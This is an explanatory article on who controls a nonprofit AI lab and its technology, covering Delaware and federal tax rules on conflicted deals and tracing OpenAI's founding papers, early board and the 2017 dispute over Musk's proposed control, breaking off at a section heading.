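# Who controls a nonprofit AI lab and its technology when founders dominate the board

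## How a nonprofit lab is controlled and how it may dispose of its technology

A nonprofit AI lab develops artificial intelligence inside a charity rather than a company with shareholders. The best-known example is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its founders include Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Elon Musk, who gave money and sat on its early board. Such a lab can come to hold models, code and patents worth billions of dollars. Because nobody owns the lab, its directors decide who may use that technology and at what price. Conflicts of interest arise when some of those directors are founders with companies of their own, because they may represent both the lab and their own company in a deal.

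### A corporation without owners

American nonprofits are formed under state law, and OpenAI chose Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 114. Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2024), a nonstock corporation cannot issue shares. A nonprofit nonstock corporation also has no "membership interests", so nobody holds a share of its profits or a right to receive its assets. It can have members, but they have only a vote. Closing the lab would not give the founders its assets either. Under the Treasury's rules for charities, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1.501(c)(3)–1* (2019), a nonprofit qualifies for tax exemption only if its assets would pass on dissolution to another charitable purpose, or to government for a public purpose.

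The board therefore holds the power. By default, under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a majority of all directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides. In an ordinary company, shareholders can vote directors out. In a nonprofit, that power belongs to the members, but many nonprofits have no members apart from the directors. Such a board is self-perpetuating because the sitting directors choose their successors and remove their colleagues.

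Formal control is the legal power to appoint directors or to decide a matter by vote. On a five-person board, three votes always secure it, but two can be enough. Three directors are a quorum, so if only three attend a meeting, two founders among them can pass a resolution. The corporation's charter can also give a particular director more than one vote.

### What the directors owe

Directors have a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to act as an ordinarily prudent person would in the same position. An official comment published by the South Carolina Legislature adds that directors must spend enough time on the corporation's affairs to know which matters need their attention. The duty of care is not very demanding. Delaware directors may rely in good faith on what officers and experts tell them. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA, said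 in an interview for the Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025) that "business judgment goes pretty far" and that directors probably carry insurance anyway.

Loyalty means deciding in the charity's interest and not one's own, and regulators examine it more closely. Andrew Steinberg, a nonprofit lawyer interviewed in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (Beaty, 2024), said that regulators care mostly about how a board reached its decision. They will often defer to the directors as long as none of them stands to gain.

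Federal tax law also restricts private gain. Section 501(c)(3) exempts charitable, scientific and educational organisations from income tax if no part of their net earnings "inures" to private individuals. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) distinguishes two prohibitions. Private inurement happens when an insider, someone with control or influence over the charity, takes value out of it, and any amount is grounds for revoking the exemption. Private benefit covers gains to anyone, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tolerates it when it is incidental to the public good the charity does.

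A lab can still do business with its founder. According to the IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025), insiders may receive fair market value for goods and services. The test is whether the people in control guarded the charity's interests at every stage and dealt with insiders at arm's length. A deal can fail that test even if the charity makes money from it.

A fair price does not always protect a nonprofit's tax exemption. The Treasury's regulation gives a hypothetical example that closely resembles a founder-led lab. A nonprofit teaches a programme that its president devised. The president's own company owns the rights to the programme, licenses them to the nonprofit for a royalty and sets the tuition fees. If the licence ends, the company also gets any new course materials the nonprofit has written, free of charge. The nonprofit does not qualify for exemption, even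 if the royalty is reasonable, because its only activity benefits the president and the company. A lab that works mainly to supply its founder's company with model weights has the same problem, even if the weights are fairly valued.

### Publishing, licensing and selling

An AI lab's intellectual property (IP) consists of its patents, copyrights and trade secrets, including model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), code and unpublished methods. The board can do roughly four things with this IP.

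A nonprofit lab can publish its technology, letting anyone read the paper or download the weights. The board then gives up most of its chance to charge for the technology, and it cannot restore secrecy if it later changes its mind, because it cannot recall the copies.

The lab can keep title to the technology and license it to anyone on the same terms. It still earns fees and can use its own work. The board gives up the power to choose among users and the premium that a single customer would pay to keep competitors out.

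Under an exclusive licence, the lab keeps title to its technology, but the board cannot license the same rights to anyone else while the licence lasts. Depending on the wording, the lab itself may also be barred from using the technology. The effect depends heavily on how long the licence runs, which uses it covers, whether it includes future inventions, and what ends it. A perpetual exclusive licence over everything the lab has made and will make has nearly the same practical effect as a sale.

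A sale also transfers title to the technology. The board keeps control of the proceeds, which must stay in charitable use, but it can limit what the buyer does next only through the terms of the sale contract.

Tax law treats these choices differently. If a lab claims exemption as a scientific organisation and keeps more than an insubstantial part of its patents, copyrights, processes or formulae, it must make them available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis. The Code of Federal Regulations allows exclusive rights only if there is no other practicable way to put the invention to public use. A drug that no manufacturer would develop without protection from rivals might qualify, but exclusivity looks much harder to defend for a language model that several companies would be willing to license at the same time. In a 1965 ruling on grants for farm machinery, the IRS reasoned that patents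 licensed restrictively to selected manufacturers benefit those manufacturers, and the public only indirectly.

The rule has limits. It dates from around 1960, and its wording fits patents better than model weights. A lab may also claim tax exemption on another ground, such as being an educational organisation, though the general ban on private benefit still applies.

### When a director is on the other side of the deal

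An interested director is one who stands to gain personally from a decision before the board. Section 144 of the Delaware Code sets out procedures that can protect a deal involving such a director from challenge. Delaware rewrote the section in March 2025. The Delaware State Senate's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) shows that under the old wording, following the procedures meant only that the conflict alone did not make the deal void. Following them now prevents a court from undoing the deal, or awarding damages against a director, because of the conflict. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Safe Harbor Procedures For Conflicted Transactions* (2026) reports that the state's supreme court has since upheld the change.

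Under Delaware law, a nonprofit lab's board can get this protection in two ways. A majority of the disinterested directors can approve the deal, in good faith and without gross negligence, after the material facts are disclosed to all the directors. Alternatively, the deal can be fair to the corporation, a test that the law firm Skadden (2025) ties to the courts' older "entire fairness" doctrine, under which judges examine both the bargaining and the price. Companies with stockholders can also get the protection through a vote of the disinterested ones, but the law excludes nonprofits from that option.

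A director counts as disinterested only if they are not a party to the deal, have no material interest in it, and have no family, financial, professional or employment tie to an interested person that would be likely to cloud their judgement. Being chosen by the founder does not by itself disqualify a director. This is a large concession on a self-perpetuating board, where the founders may have picked every disinterested director.

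The protection also has a gap that matters more to a charity than to a company. Anyone with the right to sue can still argue that the deal broke the charter, the bylaws or an agreement with a government authority. A properly approved licence can therefore still be invalidated because it lies outside the lab's stated purpose, which is one reason the wording of founding documents, including OpenAI's, has mattered so much.

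California is stricter with nonprofits incorporated there. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Law* describes a statutory ban on self-dealing with listed exceptions, including approval by the attorney general or a court. Directors can also notify the attorney general without seeking approval, which shortens the time anyone has to sue over the deal.

### An example: two founders and an exclusive licence

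Northmoor, a hypothetical Delaware lab, has five directors. Two of them, Ruiz and Hale, founded the lab and also own a company, Quarry, which has offered $40 million for an exclusive ten-year licence to Northmoor's best model.

Ruiz and Hale must disclose their stake and any part they played in shaping the offer. The other three directors then decide, and two votes are enough. Delaware law lets the founders stay in the room, count towards the quorum and vote, but their votes don't count towards earning the protection. If one of the other three is Northmoor's chief scientist and reports to Hale, that job probably makes the scientist conflicted too, which would leave only two directors without a conflict.

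| Conflicted directors | Disinterested directors | What approval takes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Two of the three |
| 3 | 2 | A committee of the two, both in favour |
| 4 | 1 | No valid committee; the board must add independent directors or prove the deal fair |

The board must first determine that each committee member is disinterested, and section 144 does not expressly bar the founders from taking part in that decision.

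Federal law tests the price against fair market value. Miller explains in *Easier Compliance Is Goal of New Intermediate Sanction Regulations* that this is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller when neither is under compulsion and both know the relevant facts. The test covers a licence because it applies to the right to use property as well as to property itself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the IRS must presume that the price is fair if the board meets three conditions. People without a conflict must approve the deal in advance. They must rely on proper evidence of value, such as independent appraisals or bids from an open competition. By the next meeting or within 60 days, whichever is later, they must also record the terms, the data, who was present and who voted. These conditions are stricter than Delaware's because Ruiz and Hale may answer questions but must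 leave before the debate and the vote.

Suppose an independent appraiser values the licence at $100 million and a rival bids nearly as much. If the board signs at $40 million anyway, the founders' company has received an excess benefit of $60 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, the insiders who benefited owe a tax of 25% of the excess benefit, here $15 million, and a further 200%, or $120 million, if they do not correct the deal in time. To correct it, Quarry would have to pay back the shortfall in cash or, if Northmoor agreed, return the licence. Directors who knowingly approved the deal owe 10%, capped at $20,000 for the whole transaction. A director who votes no ordinarily owes nothing.

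The penalties are therefore severe for the founders but minimal for the colleagues who approved the deal with little scrutiny. Even at full price, Northmoor would struggle to show that an exclusive licence was the only practicable way to serve the public if the rival would have accepted a non-exclusive one.

In another of the Treasury's hypothetical examples, a charity's board sells a building far too cheaply to a company in which the charity's chief executive owns all the voting stock. The board later discovers the error, dismisses the chief executive, hires lawyers to recover the money and adopts a conflicts-of-interest policy, all before the IRS starts an examination. These steps allow the charity to keep its tax exemption, but they require a board that can dismiss the person who profited.

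All of this also assumes that Northmoor is a public charity, with money from many sources. A lab funded by one or two founders may be a private foundation, which faces stricter rules. The tax on self-dealing by private foundations generally applies even when the charity gets full value, so Quarry could owe it no matter what price it paid.

### Control without a majority

Ruiz and Hale have two votes out of five and might still get their licence. Effective control is the ability to get one's way in practice, whatever the vote count. The tax rules recognise this, and the IRS guide explains that courts decide who is an insider by who actually has control, not by job title. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.4958-3 Definition of disqualified person*, voting directors and chief executives count as insiders automatically. For anyone else, having founded the organisation, given it a lot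 of money or held authority over much of its budget is evidence of insider status. The rule covers the five years before the deal, so a founder cannot escape it by resigning just beforehand.

Choosing directors is the slowest way for a founder to gain influence over the board. A founder who helps choose each new director can, after a few years, have a board of friends who are all legally disinterested. Funding gives influence faster, because a lab that depends on one donor for next year's computing bill will hesitate to refuse that donor anything. Influence through information is less visible. Directors may rely on what the officers report, and a founder who runs the lab largely decides what reaches them.

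Staff loyalty may be the strongest source of leverage in AI, where much of a lab's value is the knowledge of people who can leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most employees threatened to quit. Such a threat is more credible when an outside business can hire the staff. If Quarry can hire Northmoor's researchers immediately, the three independent directors are bargaining over a model that nobody may be left to improve. Fair market value assumes a seller under no compulsion, but these directors would be under pressure to sell.

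### Who can check the board

State attorneys general supervise charities, and Chan Loui believes they can remove a board and appoint a new one. OpenAI is supervised by the attorneys general of Delaware, where it incorporated, and California, where it keeps almost all its assets. The IRS can tax the insiders, revoke the tax exemption, or do both. Courts can judge whether a deal was fair and order a remedy, but only after someone with the right to sue brings a case. Who has that right, besides an attorney general, became a central dispute in Musk's litigation against OpenAI.

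## OpenAI's founding rules on who would get its technology, 2015 to 2018

In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman suggested to Elon Musk an AI project whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Altman then ran the startup investor Y Combinator. His email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts. A month later Altman proposed a board of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant when it was unclear. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

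By 20 November Altman had a more detailed plan, which he described in an email that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The lab would be a Delaware nonprofit with Altman, Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever on its board, and they would add two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Musk did not comment on the rule, but he objected that the lab sounded like a YC subsidiary and thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better.

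The bylaws that took effect six weeks later contain no such rule. The board could still stop a release, because the bylaws put all the corporation's activities under its direction. But a consent rule would have required staff to bring dangerous work to the directors for a vote before releasing it. Without one, a release could go ahead unless the board intervened or set its own policy.

### An open-source clause with a condition

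OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes the lab's founding papers. The certificate of incorporation is dated 8 December 2015, three days before the lab's public announcement. It gives the corporation's specific purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. Under the certificate, the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open-sourcing software means publishing its code under a licence that lets anyone use and change it.

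The clause gives the board a lot of discretion. "Seek to" requires only an attempt. "For the public benefit" may describe the aim of open-sourcing, or it may limit the duty to releases that would benefit the public. "When applicable" is the loosest phrase, because the certificate doesn't say when open-sourcing applies or who decides, so the decision falls to the board. Just before this clause, the certificate says more firmly that the technology "will benefit the public", so a board could argue that keeping a model private and selling access to it was the better way to benefit people.

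A board that held back a model because it could help someone build a weapon could easily defend that decision under the clause. A board that held back a model to earn licence fees for further research would have a weaker but arguable case, since the certificate does not ban charging. A board that never considered open-sourcing anything would struggle to show that it was seeking to do so.

The certificate is much stricter about money, and its rules there are not qualified by "seek to" or "when applicable". It dedicates the corporation's property "irrevocably" to its purposes, and no part of the income or assets may benefit a director, officer or other private person.

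The directors could also change the certificate by their own vote. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control, quotes a later version whose stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". AGI is roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work. It is less clear that an amendment could free assets donated under the older wording, given the word "irrevocably".

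### Directors who elected themselves

OpenAI's January 2016 bylaws allow one to seven directors and make those directors the corporation's only members. As members, they elect the board each year, set its size and can remove any director with or without cause. They also vote on mergers, dissolution and any sale, lease or transfer of all or substantially all the assets, and only they can amend the bylaws.

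In a charity with a wide membership, the members' right to approve a sale restrains the board. At OpenAI the members were the directors themselves, so if they agreed to sell all of the lab's technology, the same people then voted on whether to approve the sale. A smaller deal, such as a licence for one model, did not need the members' approval.

Directors could remove a colleague more easily than they could make most other decisions. The board could act without a meeting only if every director consented in writing, but the members needed only enough signatures to carry a vote at a full meeting, and they did not have to give notice. On a board of three, two directors could remove the third in writing. OpenAI's board used its power to remove Altman in November 2023.

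The certificate and the bylaws contradict each other on membership. Under the certificate, the corporation "shall not have any members", and Delaware law ranks a certificate above bylaws. According to Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax data, OpenAI also answered no to the question about members on its 2016 tax return. The conflict makes no difference to most decisions, because the same people would make them as the board, but it matters for removing a director. The bylaws let the board, as opposed to the members, remove a director only as far as the certificate permits, and the certificate does not mention removal.

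### Who held the seats

The California registration, which the attorney general's office received on 28 August 2017, lists three directors: Musk, Altman and Chris Clark, who was also OpenAI's president. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a summary of the lab's tax returns, lists the same three for 2016 and a larger board later.

| Date | Directors | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Musk, Altman, Sutskever and two outsiders | Altman's plan |
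| 2016 | Musk, Altman, Clark | Tax return |
| August 2017 | Musk, Altman, Clark | California registration |
| During 2017 | Musk, Altman, Clark, Greg Brockman, Holden Karnofsky | Tax return |
| During 2018 | Altman, Brockman, Karnofsky, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Sue Yoon; Musk until 21 February | Tax return |

Three is the best-supported number of directors for 2016 and probably for the first half of 2017, but two sources give higher totals. The count matters because two founders are a majority of three but a minority of five. The Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* refers to four founding directors. The fourth may be Jonathan Levy, who signed the certificate as incorporator, but the registration and the tax returns list him only as an officer. Siviq's data for 2016 show five voting board members, four of them independent, although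 the same return names only three directors. Five would match Altman's plan, but no filing identifies the other two.

Musk and Altman could therefore decide anything they agreed on. If they disagreed, Clark, who was also the lab's chief operating officer, had the deciding vote. The board could remove officers at will, so the two founders together could have ended both Clark's job and directorship. The returns for 2016 to 2018 list Sutskever, whom Altman had wanted on the board, only as research director.

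OpenAI gained its first director from outside the founding circle through a grant. In March 2017 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, would join the board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. The August registration omits him, so either he had not yet taken the seat or the form was out of date. At $10 million a year, the grant equalled about 30% of the contributions OpenAI reported for 2017. Karnofsky also shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

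Musk resigned in February 2018, after a failed bid for control. Of the six other directors on that year's return, four had no job at OpenAI. The directors already on the board had elected all of them.

### Deals with a director's own company

Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Altman ran YC, so either might have wanted OpenAI's technology for another organisation. The bylaws' article on interested directors covers contracts with a director and with any organisation in which a director has a financial interest or serves as a director or officer. It follows the wording Delaware law used before its 2025 rewrite, so if the disinterested directors approved a contract, or its terms were fair, that meant only that the conflict alone did not make the contract void.

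On a board of three, the article could produce odd results. If Tesla had asked in 2016 for a licence to OpenAI's robotics code, for example, Musk would have had a conflict of interest, and both Altman and Clark would have had to approve.

If YC had asked instead, Altman would have been conflicted. Clark might have been too, because a related organisation paid $164,871 of Clark's 2016 salary and OpenAI only $40,942. If that organisation belonged to YC, Musk would have been the only disinterested director. The bylaws let the disinterested directors approve a deal even when they are too few for a quorum, so, read literally, they would have let Musk approve it alone. Delaware's current law prevents this by requiring a committee of at least two.

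Founders had financial dealings with the lab. ProPublica's summary flags conflict-of-interest transactions in OpenAI's tax returns for both 2016 and 2017. That category includes loans from directors, so one of the flagged transactions may be the $10 million Altman lent OpenAI in its first year.

### Free patents and retained ownership

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it promised to publish its results and make its patents royalty-free, as Backchannel's *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (2015) reported. Nine months later, the lab applied for tax exemption. According to the Associated Press, it told the IRS that it "intends to retain the ownership of any intellectual property it develops".

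The two statements are compatible, because a royalty-free patent still has an owner, who lets others use the invention without charge. Keeping ownership is also a normal safeguard for a charity, since it stops founders and staff from taking the technology when they leave. But it also lets the board change its mind, because an owner that licenses its current work freely can license new work on other terms.

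The patent promise was also narrow. Patents already disclose inventions to the public, and a lab could honour the promise by patenting nothing and keeping its model weights and unpublished methods secret. The promise to publish results went much further, but only the certificate's qualified clause gave it legal form.

OpenAI made broader statements in its tax application. It told the IRS that it would regularly release research results and share software under open-source licences. It said it did not plan to form joint ventures with for-profit companies or take part in developing commercial products. It also said it intended to make its research "freely available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis", wording that closely follows the Treasury's rule for scientific organisations. Whether that rule bound OpenAI depends partly on what kind of charity it was. The registration describes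 a "scientific research organization", but the certificate lists only charitable and educational purposes.

The IRS granted the exemption in November 2016 and classified OpenAI as a public charity, which spared it the stricter self-dealing rules for private foundations. Approval did not permanently bind OpenAI to the plans in its application. Andrew Steinberg, the nonprofit lawyer, told the Associated Press that an organisation whose plans change must report the change on its annual returns, which OpenAI did. He saw no problem with a structure that developed after the IRS had reviewed the application.

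### How the founders came to expect less openness

The founders had privately accepted a limit on openness before they made those statements to the IRS. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded an email whose writer argued that open-sourcing AI could increase the danger to the world. In his reply, Sutskever considered a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves very quickly once it passes some threshold. He argued that if this happened and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would allow someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe one.

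Sutskever told Musk that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later. OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, its first public response to Musk's lawsuit.

The main text of that post leaves out the end of Sutskever's sentence, where he added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short term and possibly the medium term, for recruitment. The missing words support Musk's side a little, because they show that the founders planned a period of full openness, but they also support OpenAI's, because Sutskever saw this openness as a way to hire people and expected it to end.

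The exchange was informal and changed no legal document, but it is good evidence of how Musk, who held one of the three votes, understood "when applicable". Altman also received Sutskever's email, but the archive contains no reply from him. Outsiders mostly heard a different emphasis. As late as August 2017, OpenAI's registration described a lab that "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way".

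The founders were partly open about the limit on sharing. In March 2016 Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, prepared an answer for *Wired* saying that giving research away was the best approach for now, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the answer. A year later Open Philanthropy wrote that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because institutions might need to keep some breakthroughs secure. It added that OpenAI had since published material consistent with Open Philanthropy's view.

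The limit became official policy in April 2018 with OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles. The lab was still publishing most of its research, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in future, and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. Altman sent Musk a draft a week before publication, and Musk, who had left the board by then, replied that it sounded fine. Unlike the certificate, the Charter gave a reason for withholding research, but it did not amend the certificate or the bylaws.

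### Should two founders have had this discretion?

The best argument for discretion is that publication cannot be undone. A lab that finds something dangerous needs someone who can block its release, perhaps within days. OpenAI's board could meet on 48 hours' notice, or act at once if every director agreed in writing. A vote of outsiders would be slower, and the voters would have to learn the secret to decide whether to keep it. Theft was also a worry. OpenAI's collection of emails shows that Musk forwarded an article on China's AI plans in July 2017, commenting that "they will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop".

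In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher then working at Tesla, made another argument against publishing in an email to Musk. He wrote that a lab without Google's money might make things worse by publishing, since Google could copy any advance and use it at scale. Musk forwarded the email and called it "exactly right". This argument would justify much more secrecy than Sutskever's, because it applies to almost any useful result, however harmless.

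The objection to the founders' discretion is that the safety argument shows only that somebody should be able to withhold technology, not that Musk and Altman should decide. Donors, researchers and the public had no vote, and the insiders were to choose even the two outsiders in Altman's plan. The lab also depended on its founders' money, so a director who objected to a major donor's wishes put its budget at risk. Backers had pledged more than $1 billion, and Musk had privately promised to cover whatever others did not, but the tax returns for 2016 to 2018 show total contributions of only about $97 million.

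Secrecy also conflicted with the founders' theory of safety. In the same answers for *Wired*, Brockman argued that many AI agents of roughly equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. If a lab withholds its most capable system, the agents are no longer equal, and the lab has the advantage.

The objection seems stronger, because the founders could have kept secrets without such unchecked discretion. The bylaws could have allowed the board to withhold technology only for stated safety reasons and by a recorded vote. They could also have required that vote to include at least one director whom the founders had not chosen and who was bound to confidentiality. Altman's consent rule would have supplied part of this, because it required a vote to release dangerous technology, though not to withhold harmless technology.

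### What the papers required of the board

The board had to use OpenAI's assets for its charitable purpose and keep them from enriching insiders. Contracts with a director's company had to meet the conditions in the bylaws. The board probably also had to consider in good faith whether to open-source its technology, since the commitment that OpenAI "will seek to" do so must require something.

The founding papers did not require the board to publish any particular model or to give everyone the same access. They did not ban exclusive licences, or moving the technology into a company, as long as the deal served the charitable purpose and did not enrich insiders. The tax rules might have been stricter on exclusivity, but only the IRS could enforce them. The board needed a reason connected to the public benefit to withhold technology, but the papers did not require it to record that reason or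 share it outside the board.

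## The 2017 negotiation over Musk's control of OpenAI

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders expected to need far more computing power than donors would pay for. In a June email, Sutskever told Musk that each experiment on the lab's bot for the video game Dota 2 already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and that the full version of the game would need experiments at least ten times as large. In a July email, Sutskever asked for 5,000 graphics chips in place of the lab's 600. He estimated that the hardware would cost up to $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. He thought AGI would eventually take less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI published both emails in 2024.

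Musk was giving $5 million a quarter, so a year of his gifts would have covered the July request. By November the estimate for 2018 had risen to $150 million, more than four times what donors gave in 2017. Brockman wrote the figure in a private journal, which OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes at length, and added that more money would not make the lab move faster just then. The case for a company rested mostly on what the founders expected AI to cost a few years later.

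In December 2016, Musk wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". The email is in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of trial exhibits. He said much the same to Brockman in July 2017, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Brockman proposed that a for-profit handle research and hardware from 2018. On 11 August, OpenAI's bot beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

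### What Musk asked for

Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever then negotiated for about six weeks. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and advised OpenAI, carried messages between them. She later testified that the four considered many structures, some of them crazy, but never all agreed on one (Local News Matters, 2026). Musk rejected the first proposal, four equal shares, according to court notes by Lopatto (2026).

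On 28 August Zilis summarized for Musk what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. They would give Musk more control if he spent more time on the company. Their one fixed condition was an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with power spread more widely after the first two or three years. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to start a company.

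Musk wanted more than half the shares. Zilis texted Brockman on 4 September that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60%. Musk told the others that he didn't care about equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Brockman and Sutskever drew up a share table that gave Musk 51.20% and the other three founders 11.01% each, which left less than 16% for everyone else. Selling 2.5% of the company to new investors would have taken Musk below half if he bought none of the new shares.

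Musk also wanted to be chief executive. Brockman testified that Musk at first seemed open to Altman taking the job, but in the end "said people needed to know he was in charge", according to an Associated Press entry in ABC7 News's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

On 15 September Jared Birchall, Musk's wealth manager, registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI presents it as Musk's creation, but Musk did not hide the plan from the others. That September he texted Zilis that he had promised Brockman and Sutskever such a company. He also told them in a call that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form".

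Registering the company did not transfer any technology to it. The nonprofit owned OpenAI's models and code, so the new company would have had to buy or license them, and no price appears in the emails that OpenAI has published from that September. The nonprofit's board was also badly placed to approve a deal, because Musk and Altman, two of the three directors in OpenAI's August filing, would both have owned shares in the buyer. Clark, the third, was an employee, and the share table set aside equity for employees by name. Karnofsky, who joined the board that year, may have been the only director who would not have received shares. Altman told Zilis that the plan had "irked" Karnofsky, who might give more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit.

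### Four seats and a promise to dilute them

Sutskever offered Musk three seats on the new company's board, with one each for himself, Altman and Brockman. With three of the six votes, Musk could have blocked any decision but not passed one alone. Musk replied on 13 September that he should appoint four of seven directors, which would give him a majority. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because he wanted the board to grow to 12 people and probably 16.

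| Directors | Musk's seats | Musk's share of votes | Votes needed to add or remove a director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | 7 |
| 12 | 4 | 33% | 11 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 15 |

An eighth director would have ended Musk's majority, and a board of 16 would have left him with the 25% that he called his minimum comfort level. But his email also required all but one of the existing directors to approve any new one, so any two of his four appointees could have kept out an eighth director indefinitely. Musk set no date for the board to grow and no penalty if it didn't, so his promise did not bind him.

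The plan was genuine, though. Once Musk had let the board grow, he could not have dismissed the new directors to recover his majority, because removing a director also took all but one of the votes. He also had a commercial reason to let it grow, since he expected each new lead investor to take a seat. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Musk compared the plan with Tesla, where his stake has fallen from a majority to about 15%. But even on a board of 16, his four appointees could have vetoed every new director and every dismissal.

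Musk's email set no date for his control to end, though one would have been easy to add and Brockman and Sutskever had asked for one two weeks earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk spoke of needing control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect. Altman also recalled that when the others asked what would happen to this control if Musk died, Musk said that maybe he should pass it to his children. Altman was a defendant with good reason to tell the story this way, but the missing date in Musk's own email is consistent with his account.

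### The "Honest Thoughts" letter

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". The day before, they had been close to a final commitment. They still wanted to work with Musk, and offered to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves "easily firable". But they now objected to the structure, and their argument went roughly like this:

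1. The structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".
2. Musk's statement that he did not want such control was not a safeguard. The talks had shown how much control mattered to him, and he might keep it as the company got closer to AGI, whatever he intended now.
3. The others could not restrain him by threatening to leave, because a company on track to AGI would matter more than any individual.
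4. OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk feared one under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, and they shared that fear.
5. The founders could create some other structure that avoided the danger.

They concluded that it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to". They were judging the structure by what it would let Musk do, whatever he intended. There is good reason to judge it that way, because intentions can change and control can pass to somebody else, as Musk's remark about his children illustrates.

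The count of board seats supports their claim about Musk's path to control, but their claim about leaving is more doubtful. Musk had told them that the ability to leave was their greatest power, and in November 2023 OpenAI employees did help reverse a board decision by threatening to quit. But that threat helped a chief executive against his board. Staff might find it much harder to restrain a chief executive who also controls the board.

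The last step of their argument is the weakest, because they did not describe the other structure. If only Musk could have raised the billions, refusing him might have left AGI to Google, and they would have had to compare two possible dictators. Musk thought this was the real choice. In December 2018 he put the chance of OpenAI being relevant next to Google, without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%." He was wrong about the money, since the others found large investors after forming a company in 2019. The structures they built may not pass the test in their own letter, though. OpenAI's original nonprofit did not clearly pass it either, since two founders who agreed could outvote the third director.

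Sutskever and Brockman had doubts about Altman too. They wrote that they had not been able to fully trust his judgements because "we don't understand your cost function". In machine learning, a cost function is the quantity a system is trained to minimise. Altman also wanted to be chief executive, and his stated reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

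Yet they also thought that the nonprofit had worked because Altman was a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk. They admitted that they were much worse at counterbalancing him, and that the prospect of money had kept them from pressing the issue of control: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" On their account, OpenAI's main protection against either founder was the other. That protection would end when one of them left, as Musk did five months later.

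Musk answered within ten minutes. He told Brockman and Sutskever to either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. According to Zilis, Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and planned to take ten days away to think.

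### Musk's donations as a lever

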